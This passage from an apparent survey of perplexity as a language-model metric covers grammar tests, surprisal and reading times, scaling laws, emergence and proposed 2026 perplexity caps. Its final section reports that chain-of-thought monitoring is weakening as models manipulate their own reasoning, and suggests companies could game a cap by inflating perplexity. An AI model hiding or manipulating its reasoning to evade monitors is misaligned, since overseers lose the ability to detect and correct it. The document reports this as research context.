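In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) assembled 34 sets of such tests, most with 20 to 30 items. Some test harder constructions than agreement. In "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", readers first take "kicked" as the main verb and stumble at "found". The sentence is easier if "kicked" is replaced with "forgotten" or "who was kicked". A model passes the item only if it assigns "found" a higher probability in both easier versions than in the original, and if the choice of verb matters less when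 the sentence includes "who was". Random guessing would pass about 25 percent of all items. Hu and colleagues designed most of the tests so that an n-gram model using four words of context could not beat chance.

### Perplexity against grammar scores

They trained five kinds of model on samples of newspaper text. Besides a standard LSTM, a GPT-2 Transformer and an n-gram model, they used two recurrent networks built for sentence structure. The ON-LSTM has a design that favours nested phrases, and the RNNG (recurrent neural network grammar) learns to predict each sentence together with its parse tree. Their perplexities on the same test text were:

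| Model | 1 million tokens | 5 million | 14 million | 42 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.2 | 65.5 | 59.1 | 57.1 |
| ON-LSTM | 71.8 | 54.0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| RNNG | 122.5 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2 | 529.9 | 183.1 | 37.0 | 32.1 |
| N-gram, four words of context | 240.2 | 158.6 | 125.6 | 106.1 |

The RNNG had a higher perplexity than the LSTM at every training size, yet its average grammar score was clearly better. GPT-2 had the worst perplexity and grammar scores of the neural models when trained on the two small samples, and the best when trained on the two large ones. Among the other neural models, Hu and colleagues found no simple relation between perplexity and grammar score, especially when the models had the same amount of training text. The type of model affected the grammar score more than the amount of text did.

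Each training sample contained the smaller ones, and Hu and colleagues tested all models on the same text. But they replaced words that occurred only once in a sample with markers for unknown words, so the vocabulary grew from 24,000 words in the smallest sample to 170,000 in the largest. Scores in different columns are therefore not strictly comparable. The safest comparisons are between the LSTM, ON-LSTM and RNNG within one column, because they shared a vocabulary.

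The GPT-2 that Hu and colleagues trained used the original GPT-2's subwords, which its developers had built from a far larger collection of web text. When Hu and colleagues trained it on whole words instead, its perplexity stayed good but its grammar score fell sharply. The RNNG also had outside help, since its parse trees came from an existing parser. The models ranged from 13 to 135 million parameters, and Hu and colleagues did little tuning. The study is therefore good evidence that perplexity can miss differences in how well small models learn grammar, but weaker evidence about which architecture learns it best.

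### Why the sentences come in pairs

A sentence can be improbable because its grammar is wrong or because people rarely want to say what it means. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) show that GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", because few people write about several moons. Comparing two sentences with nearly the same meaning avoids this problem, because any difference in probability then comes mostly from the grammar.

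GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B chose the grammatical sentence in about 80 percent of pairs. The researchers then pooled the sentences and tested whether scoring each one could separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical. With the best of five scores, a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. One of the five was the average log-probability per token, which is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so perplexity is a poor detector of bad grammar even in a single sentence.

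Pairs can also be too easy. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests models in several languages on words such as "ever", which usually need a negative or a question earlier in the sentence. Across 14 models, the best predictor of success on a pair was whether simple n-gram counts could solve it, regardless of the model's size. A high score on pairs that n-gram counts can solve may show little more than knowledge of common word sequences.

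### Surprisal and reading speed

Psychologists call the loss on a single word its surprisal, usually measured in bits. According to surprisal theory, which Hale and Levy developed in the 2000s, the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal, so people should read predictable words faster.

Testing the theory requires an estimate of how predictable each word is to a reader. Researchers can ask people to guess the next word, but estimating the probability of a word that one person in a thousand would guess takes many thousands of participants. Language models can provide estimates more easily. In the 2010s, these models still predicted text much worse than people did, so psychologists expected better models to match readers' expectations more closely.

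Goodkind and Bicknell (2018), in *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function*, tested this with the Dundee Corpus, which records the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper editorials. They first predicted how long each reader looked at each word from its length, its frequency and similar factors. Then they added the surprisal of the current word and the one before it, and measured how much the fit improved (as a gain in log-likelihood, where higher is better):

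| Model | Perplexity | Improvement in fit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous word | 291 | 151 |
| Previous two words | 191 | 218 |
| Previous three words | 172 | 224 |
| Previous four words | 169 | 228 |
| LSTM | 113 | 231 |
| LSTM and four-word model, equal weights | 76 | 280 |
| LSTM and four-word model, best weights | 73 | 284 |

A straight line through the seven points accounts for 94 percent of the variation in fit. The LSTM falls below the line because its perplexity was a third lower than the four-word model's but its fit was almost the same. It was the only one of the seven models without n-gram counts.

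### Where the relation reverses

*Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison in English and Japanese, with 111 models in each language that varied in architecture, amount of training text and length of training. In English the rank correlation between perplexity and fit was −0.87, which confirmed the earlier result. In Japanese it was −0.68 for models with a perplexity above 400 but +0.53 for those below, so among the models below 400, lower perplexity went with a worse fit. The Japanese model with the best fit was an LSTM trained on a tenth of the text for only 1,000 steps.

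Their explanation was that Japanese readers spread their effort less evenly. Relative to the average, reading times varied 1.7 times as much as in English, and they depended strongly on whether a phrase was built around a noun, a verb or a modifier. Training pushes the surprisal of every word towards zero, and in the Japanese models with the lowest perplexity, surprisal differed less between these types of phrase. The Japanese data covered only 218 sentences, against 2,478 in English, and gave reading times for whole phrases instead of words.

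The same reversal soon appeared in English, which weakens an explanation based on Japanese. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested 17 Transformers from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on the Dundee Corpus and a second dataset in which 181 people read stories by pressing a key to reveal each word. In all three families and on both datasets, the smallest model fitted reading times best, and each larger model fitted them worse despite its lower perplexity.

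Oh and Schuler traced the errors to names, other nouns and adjectives. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a probability close to 1, so the predicted reading time is very short, but people take longer over names than over ordinary nouns. On such groups of words, the largest model's average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest model's, which means it gave the actual word over four times the probability. Because a large model's surprisals are low overall, the regression also multiplies them by a larger factor to match real reading times, and so predicts times that are too long for words like "would" and "and".

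Oh and Schuler's next study, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), showed how the early finding that lower perplexity goes with a better fit to reading times could be reconciled with the later finding that larger models fit worse. It used eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order, with copies saved during training. Most fitted reading times best after about 2 billion tokens, when size made no consistent difference. By the end of training, at about 300 billion tokens, the larger the model, the worse it fitted. Oh and Schuler also trained eight much smaller models, and among the smallest of these, lower perplexity still went with a better fit, as it had for Goodkind and Bicknell.

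### Rare words, memory and n-grams

Later research has mostly confirmed the reversal and tried to explain it. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) found it in four model families on four sets of reading data, most strongly for the rarest words. Models learn to predict rare words late in training, and larger models learn to predict them more accurately.

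Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the mismatch to two kinds of memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens and retained many more facts from them. Many readers do not know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, so "Tupelo" is less predictable to them than to the model. Transformers also keep every earlier word available, and they assign probabilities close to 1 to the words of a repeated passage. People speed up when they reread a passage, but much less than exact memory would allow. Several studies have improved the fit to human reading times by limiting a model's access to earlier words, though Oh and Linzen cite one that found the opposite. They acknowledge that the evidence for their account is still mostly correlational.

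Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a simpler account. Readers usually spend less than a quarter of a second on a word, so their eyes must prepare to move on before the brain has fully combined the previous words into a meaning. The predictions that affect reading speed may therefore depend on little more than how common a word is and which word came just before it. Michaelov and Levy counted word sequences in six corpora and found that, for most measures of reading time, statistics based on single words and word pairs correlated best, while those based on longer sequences did progressively worse.

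They then compared three families of neural models at many points in training. The more a model's surprisals resembled those of a model that uses only the previous word, the better they matched the time readers first spent on each word. This correlation was at least 0.967 in every family and on both sets of reading data. It would also explain why Goodkind and Bicknell's LSTM, which had no n-gram counts, fitted reading times worse than expected from its perplexity. But other properties change along with resemblance to n-grams during training, so the experiment cannot show that the resemblance causes the better match.

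Large models may still contain predictions closer to a reader's. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) computed surprisals from the intermediate layers of 30 models, treating each layer as if it were the last. Surprisals from early layers better matched fast measures such as gaze duration, while those from later layers better matched slower responses. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) notes that this method chose the best layer for each dataset and measured the fit on the same data. With dozens of layers to choose from, some improvement is likely by chance.

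### A missed ability or a poor target

An ideal predictor, one that knew the true probability of every word, would prefer "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", so a model with low perplexity that fails this grammar test lacks an ability that the average has hidden. The same ideal predictor would match human reading times badly, because it would know facts that readers have forgotten and remember names they have lost track of. A worse fit to reading times is therefore no evidence that a model has become worse at language or that perplexity has failed to measure prediction, since people are a poor target for a model that already predicts better than they do.

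Some tests mix the two claims. Six of the 34 test sets that Hu and colleagues used in 2020 check whether a model has difficulty where human readers do, such as at "found" in the sentence about the child. According to Oh and Linzen, such sentences are only slightly harder for current models, possibly because the models can track several readings of a sentence at once. Human readers' difficulty may come partly from limits that a better predictor does not have.

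How well language models predict human reading also depends on what is measured. Michaelov and Levy cite work from 2026 in which better language models were better at predicting the N400, a brain response that occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears, but not reading time. Timkey and colleagues (2026), using eye movements from hundreds of people, found that next-word probabilities explain the early stages of reading but not the difficulty that makes readers go back and reread. If that difficulty does not come from prediction, lowering a model's perplexity would not help it explain rereading.

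Oh and Linzen recommend recurrent models for studying readers, because a fixed-size state has to discard detail, as people do. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026) gives this some support. It measured reading times at verbs separated from their subjects by up to nine words, and found that larger models within a family were no better at predicting them. At the longest distance, a Mamba model with 130 million parameters reached a correlation of 0.41, better than larger models with attention. Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Revenge of the Fallen?*, had found only that recurrent models matched Transformers at predicting human responses to language, so any advantage may be limited to links between distant words.

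## Training loss and task performance in large Transformers

Among Transformers that differ widely in size and training, those with lower perplexity have generally scored higher on exams, programming tests and school mathematics. This is the strongest evidence that perplexity tracks capability. Perplexity is much less reliable for judging which of two similar models is better, and since 2025 open models have also improved in ways that their perplexity does not reflect.

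### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a Transformer's loss changes with its size, its training text and the computation spent on training. Working at OpenAI, they trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. With plenty of text and long training, the loss on held-out text followed a power law:

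Loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, not counting the embeddings. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84:

| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 3.27 | 26 |
| 150 million | 2.74 | 16 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.30 | 10 |
| 15 billion (beyond the tested range) | 1.93 | 6.9 |

The loss also followed power laws in the amount of text and computation, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. Such small exponents mean steeply diminishing returns. Halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take about 9,000 times as many.

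A laboratory could therefore train a few cheap models, fit a straight line to their losses on logarithmic scales and predict the loss of an expensive one before training it. Loss over the course of a single run was also predictable. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss after S training steps as the model's eventual loss plus (2,100 ÷ S)^0.76. The added term is 0.17 nats after 21,000 steps and 0.03 after 210,000, so the early part of a run roughly predicts its final loss.

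They used these formulas to divide a computing budget. With ten times the computation, the best choice was a model about five times as large, trained on about twice as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this led to very large models such as GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Later models showed that too much of the budget had gone to size. LLaMA-13B used less computation than GPT-3 but trained on more tokens of better-filtered text, and it could beat GPT-3 on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

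The predictions worked because most details of a Transformer made little difference. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size. However, at a loss of 2.3, a 3 percent difference is 0.07 nats, or 7 percent in perplexity, which is more than SwiGLU gained in the 2021 test of Transformer modifications. Using a different random seed changed the loss by about 0.02.

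Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to level off eventually because text has nonzero entropy. They did not test whether a lower loss made models better at tasks, and they warned that smooth improvement in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

### Compression and benchmark scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public base models that differed in developer, tokenizer, training text and design. They measured bits per character, gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context, and used recent text that the models were unlikely to have trained on. They paired web pages with tests of knowledge and common sense, GitHub code with tests of programming, and mathematics papers with tests of mathematical reasoning.

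The correlation between average bits per character and average score on 12 benchmarks was −0.93. A linear fit predicted a model's average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points, about as much as a change in prompt wording can shift a benchmark score. On programming, Mixtral, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Jamba, a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, fell close to the same line as ordinary Transformers.

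Some models scored higher than their compression predicted. To test whether a model had seen a benchmark in training, Huang and colleagues looked at the 20% of tokens in each question to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities were high, the model had probably seen the question before. The test suggested that the Qwen models had seen two mathematics benchmarks, so Huang and colleagues left them out of the fit for mathematics. The DeepSeek-Coder models also scored well above the fitted line on two programming tests. Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had trained them on similar problems, but had no way to check.

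The result also depends on the choice of text. The correlation was much weaker between mathematics scores and compression of web pages, and between knowledge scores and compression of code. For MMLU, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. When the models solved mathematics problems by writing short programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than either did alone. Low perplexity on one kind of text is therefore good evidence only about related skills.

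*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether the relation holds unchanged for programming, since code has strict syntax and expresses abstractions through formal constructs such as functions and classes. Huang and colleagues also limited their conclusion to base models with short contexts and enough training to have acquired the relevant abilities.

### One curve for models of all sizes

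Public models differ in many ways, so a correlation among them cannot show whether loss matters independently of size. To test this, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. The models had nearly the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text, but ranged from 300 million to 32 billion parameters and from 33 billion to 3 trillion training tokens.

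Du and colleagues plotted task scores against loss and found that scores from models of every size fell on the same curve. A small model that had trained for a long time did as well as a large one that had reached the same loss sooner. When they plotted the scores against computation instead, each size had its own curve on most tasks. They measured loss on the training text, but 93 percent of the documents appeared only once, so the models were mostly predicting text they had not seen.

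The correlation between loss and score was −0.99 for TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and for HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of an event. It was weaker for MMLU (−0.90) and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K (−0.87), because scores on these did not improve steadily. Accuracy on MMLU stayed around 25 percent, the level expected from guessing among its four options, until the loss reached about 2.2 nats, a perplexity of 9, and then began to rise. Scores on a Chinese exam and a Chinese translation of GSM8K began to rise at almost the same loss.

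The threshold of 2.2 is specific to this tokenizer and mixture of text, so it doesn't show where another company's models would begin to improve. Du and colleagues did find a single curve relating loss to performance in two other families of models, Pythia and LLaMA, except that the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, early in its training, did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They thought this might come from smoothing in the published graphs from which they read the numbers.

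### Sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Many of its examples are tasks on which models scored at chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply, which is hard to reconcile with a loss that falls smoothly as models grow.

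Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jump often comes from the scoring. Suppose the answer to an addition problem has five digits, each a separate token. If the loss on each digit is L, the model gets a digit right with probability e^(−L), and all five with probability e^(−5L), assuming that errors are independent. If L halves at each step, the scores are:

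| Loss per digit | Digits right, out of five | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.8% |
| 0.4 | 3.4 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 61% |
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 78% |

The number of correct digits rises gradually from the start, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then climbs quickly. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero and appear to have no ability.

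Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the apparent jumps became smooth improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had reported sudden abilities. More than 92 percent of the reported cases used one of two all-or-nothing scores, which gave credit only for matching the answer exactly or for ranking the correct option first.

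For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong grading with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. The sudden jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models then disappeared. Du and colleagues object that the Brier score can improve without any knowledge of the answers. On four-option questions whose answers are spread evenly, a model that guesses by putting all its probability on option A scores 1.5, while one that guesses by giving every option a quarter scores 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability, and their own models did not get below it until their pre-training loss fell below a threshold. The probability these models gave to the correct option also stayed at chance until then.

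Other researchers had found that the perplexity of the correct option improved smoothly on nearly all of BIG-Bench. Du and colleagues reply that the wrong options can become more probable at the same time, so this measure, like bits per byte, can improve without the model choosing the correct option more often.

Some jumps in performance remain even when the score is continuous. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained on addition with different random seeds, and scores each by its highest loss on any token of the answer. The scores still form two groups, which suggests that some runs learn the method and others do not. The average over many runs could improve gradually even if individual models change abruptly, a pattern that the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review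 of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that sudden abilities are impossible, and the two sides agree on much of what matters for perplexity. A falling average loss does not show in advance when a model will become reliable at a particular task. Even if accuracy on every digit of a sum improves smoothly, predicting the jump in correct sums requires the loss on those digits, which are a tiny part of ordinary text. A model that gets four digits out of five right is also of little use to someone who needs correct sums.

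### Equal loss, different results

Two models with the same loss can still differ in what they have learned. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models on artificial text, such as sentences generated by a random grammar, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. The models learned to fill in hidden tokens rather than to predict the next one. Liu and colleagues then froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations to identify parts of the sentence's grammatical structure:

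| Source of the representations | Loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to hurt later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The true probabilities themselves | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row has the lowest possible loss and the worst accuracy. A list of perfect predictions contains less usable information about the grammar than the representations a network builds while learning to predict.

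Larger models also gave better representations than smaller ones with almost the same loss, raising accuracy by 2.0 to 6.9 percent depending on the type of text. Accuracy kept rising with further training after the loss stopped falling. Liu and colleagues attribute this to flatness, meaning that the loss changes little when the weights change slightly. They proved that, under certain conditions, ordinary training moves towards flatter solutions after reaching the minimum loss. They also found that flatter models did better on the later tasks.

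Du and colleagues answer that this applies only near the minimum possible loss, and that large language models are still far from it. The classifier also measures what a researcher can extract by further training, which is a different kind of test from asking a model a question.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Scale Efficiently*, found differences on real text, with models that still had room to improve. Like Narang and colleagues, they trained two-part Transformers to fill in missing spans of web pages. They then trained each model further on 17 language tasks. Kaplan and colleagues' finding held for the loss, which depended mainly on size. Task scores also depended strongly on shape, and deep, narrow models usually did better than shallow, wide ones:

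| Model | Layers in each half | Parameters | Loss | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12 | 223 million | 1.752 | 79.16 |
| Small, deepened | 24 | 193 million | 1.783 | 79.92 |
| Large | 24 | 738 million | 1.605 | 82.87 |
| Base, deepened | 36 | 621 million | 1.626 | 82.89 |
| XL | 24 | 2.9 billion | 1.487 | 84.38 |
| Large, deepened | 36 | 1.1 billion | 1.564 | 85.27 |
| XXL | 24 | 11.3 billion | 1.430 | 85.20 |
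| XL, deepened | 32 | 3.8 billion | 1.500 | 85.42 |

In all four pairs, the deeper model has fewer parameters, a higher loss and a higher task score, though the second pair is effectively a tie. Tay and colleagues chose these deep models because they did well for their size, so reversals are more common here than among randomly chosen pairs. Still, the third pair shows how misleading loss can be. The deepened Large model has 37 percent as many parameters as XL and about 8 percent higher perplexity, but it did better on all three groups of tasks.

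Du and colleagues' single curve is compatible with Tay and colleagues' reversals because the experiments varied different things. Du and colleagues varied size and training length and tested the models only with prompts. Tay and colleagues varied the models' shape and trained them on the tasks, which gives differences in architecture more chance to matter. Du and colleagues also cite evidence that, when the training text changes, low perplexity does not always go with good performance from prompts.

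### Why a strong correlation cannot rank two similar models

Tay and colleagues published the loss and average task score of 14 models, including the eight above, and the correlation between the two works out at −0.96. On a straight line fitted to the data, the score falls by about 19 points for each extra nat of loss, with a typical error of 1 point. The line predicts that XL will score 1.5 points higher than the deepened Large model, but XL scored 0.9 points lower. A single miss of this size barely affects the correlation, because the 14 scores range from 73.5 to 85.4.

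A correlation depends on how large the prediction errors are relative to the spread of the scores. If the models range from very weak to very strong, the spread is large and moderate errors barely lower the correlation. The same errors can be larger than the difference between two models of similar strength.

Huang and colleagues' typical error of 3.1 points gives a sense of the scale. If each model's error is independent and follows a normal distribution, the typical error in the gap between two models is 3.1 × √2, or 4.4 points. The chance that the model with the better predicted score actually does worse is then:

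| Predicted gap | Chance that the order is wrong |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 1% |
| 5 points | 13% |
| 2 points | 32% |
| 0 points | 50% |

Under the same assumptions, if the predicted scores of a group of models had a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation would be about −0.54 instead of −0.93, even though the line would predict each score just as accurately. A weak correlation among models of similar strength therefore does not refute the strong correlation across a wider range.

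Comparisons of architectures usually involve such groups, because researchers match the models' size and training text to isolate one change. The same explanation applies to Clarkson and Robinson's speech recognition results, which showed a strong correlation overall but a failure on a matched pair. Tay and colleagues make the same point about "zooming in", noting that a tiny model is unlikely to beat a very large one, however well designed, but that most practical decisions are between models of similar size.

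### Progress at fixed perplexity

The studies so far compared base models or trained every model further in the same way. Companies now put much more work into post-training, especially for reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov estimated how much such models improve over time when perplexity stays the same. The question had become pressing because OpenAI had proposed pacing AI development by capping perplexity.

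The measure of capability was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which gives each model a single capability rating, much like a chess rating, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. The method can therefore compare models that have not been tested on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies, and that a company can optimise for particular benchmarks without improving its model in general.

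Ivanov took every reasoning model that had both a score on the index and an available base model, apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the available machine. That left 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and release dates from January 2025 to July 2026. The fitted formula was a straight line in two variables:

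Index score = a + b × log-perplexity of the base model + c × release date

Ivanov adjusted the log-perplexity so that it did not depend on the tokenizer. The formula, which uses both perplexity and release date, accounts for 90 percent of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.90), so this figure does not show how well perplexity would do alone.

| Quantity | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain at fixed perplexity | 6.9 points | 4.8 to 9.0 (95%) |
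| Yearly gain of the best open-weight reasoning models | 13.3 points | 11.6 to 14.9 (90%) |
| First gain as a share of the second | 52% | 35 to 75% (95%) |

Given two models whose base models have the same perplexity, the formula predicts that one released 18 months after the other will score about 10 points higher. Roughly half of the open-weight progress in this period therefore came without any improvement in perplexity. Post-training is the most likely source of most of that progress, but the effect of release date reflects everything that changed over time, including how much computation the models used to answer.

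Ivanov measured perplexity on three mixtures of text from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. One was web text, one was code and one was miscellaneous material, and each combined three datasets. The three perplexities correlated strongly with one another, and the main estimate barely changed with the choice of mixture. This weakens the objection that newer models only appear to predict better because developers train them on more code. Restricting the analysis to a single company's models changed the estimate more, though 52 percent stayed within the intervals.

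Ivanov calculates that if the result applied to the leading closed models, a cap on base-model perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, particularly under a cap, because post-training and longer reasoning would then be the only ways left to improve a model. Companies would have a strong reason to spend more on both, and models could improve faster at fixed perplexity than they did between 2025 and 2026.

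They might also find ways to keep perplexity artificially high. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable it was otherwise.

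## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

AI companies usually keep the losses of their base models secret, because competitors could use them to tell how well pretraining is going. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models back to GPT-3.5, in an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later. The two companies were discussing whether AI developers should agree not to go below a certain perplexity until safety research catches up. Perplexity is harder to use as a limit than as a way to rank models, because a limit gives companies a reason to get around it.

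### Prediction as the source of ability

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the intelligence of an AI system comes mostly from training a network to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text, and that other techniques mostly make use of what this training produces. Raschka similarly writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to a task.

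If that is right, the base model's loss should be a better long-term gauge than any benchmark for a particular task, because models soon reach the top of such benchmarks and developers have to replace them. Perplexity has stayed the same measure for years, and Pachocki considers it a reliable early sign of new abilities, according to the German news article *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026). *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) notes that OpenAI has tracked it internally since at least 2019.

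Loss also has an advantage over training computation, the other obvious quantity to limit. Better training methods can produce a stronger model from the same computation, and AI systems may soon find such methods themselves. A limit on loss would still apply, since it depends on the result, not the training method. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports an example from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish of how little computation can reveal. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation, which would help to separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

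### OpenAI's numbers

The test text is source code from OpenAI's own internal codebase, which the company keeps out of its training data. Private code is less likely than public text to slip into a training set, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement. Pachocki attached abilities to several points on the curve. Raising e to the power of each log-perplexity gives the perplexities:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
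|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Usable written reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Major results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

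These perplexities are far below the 10 or so that small open models score on Wikipedia articles, probably because code has strict syntax and repeats the same names many times.

The whole fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is 0.23 nats, less than the 0.31 nats by which the Penn Treebank record fell between 2014 and 2017. The 2017 record holder still could not write a sensible paragraph, so the size of a fall can't be interpreted without knowing the text and the starting point. Small differences per token also add up. Over a 1,000-token program, 0.23 nats per token comes to 230 nats, so the newer model gives the whole program a probability about 10¹⁰⁰ times higher than GPT-3.5 does.

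Extrapolating from this record, Pachocki expects models between 0.68 and 0.70 to have abilities that will again change the field. The lower figure, 0.68, is 0.08 below the model at 0.76, the same distance as between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He does not know what the new abilities will be and thinks that developers may not be testing for them yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

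The link between mathematics and a loss of 0.76 rests on OpenAI's switch to a model at about that level. KIberblick reports that solutions to long-open problems then appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. This is better evidence than the table, which covers four years in which post-training and reasoning changed as loss fell. But a new base model usually comes with new post-training too, so the episode cannot show how much of the change was due to better prediction.

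Pachocki thinks "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could come in AI research as early as 2027 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Better pretraining would then produce models that improve pretraining further, and Pachocki doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

### The proposed limits

The essay proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a specific milestone, and a second limit would follow. The essay also calls for shared rules on how to evaluate models in the new range, how to challenge the arguments that they are safe, and what to disclose. These rules would be in place by the time anyone first uses such a model. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common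 limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage on limits in full.

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to do something wrong. In an earlier essay, *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI relies on this method because it tries not to train the reasoning text directly, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. The method is becoming weaker for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, as pretraining improves, models become much smarter without writing any reasoning.

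That third problem is a strong argument for limiting perplexity in particular. A monitor can read the steps when a model has to write out twenty of them to solve a hard problem, but a better base model that solves the same problem at once leaves no steps to read.

Pachocki named four difficulties with the proposal:

- Each company measures perplexity on its own data, so the scores are not directly comparable.
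- Perplexity does not show what a model can do. It is useful for setting limits only if one accepts that a lower score brings new abilities.
- Written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering the perplexity of the base model.
- Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, and near that floor a small improvement could matter a great deal.

The lowest average loss any model can reach is the entropy of the code, the quantity Shannon tried to estimate for English. If that entropy were 0.60 nats per token, going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 would be 38 percent of the possible improvement. If it were 0.30, the same step would be 13 percent. The curve does not show which value is closer to the truth, so we can't tell from it how much of the possible improvement a limit of 0.70 would represent.

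### How fast the loss is falling

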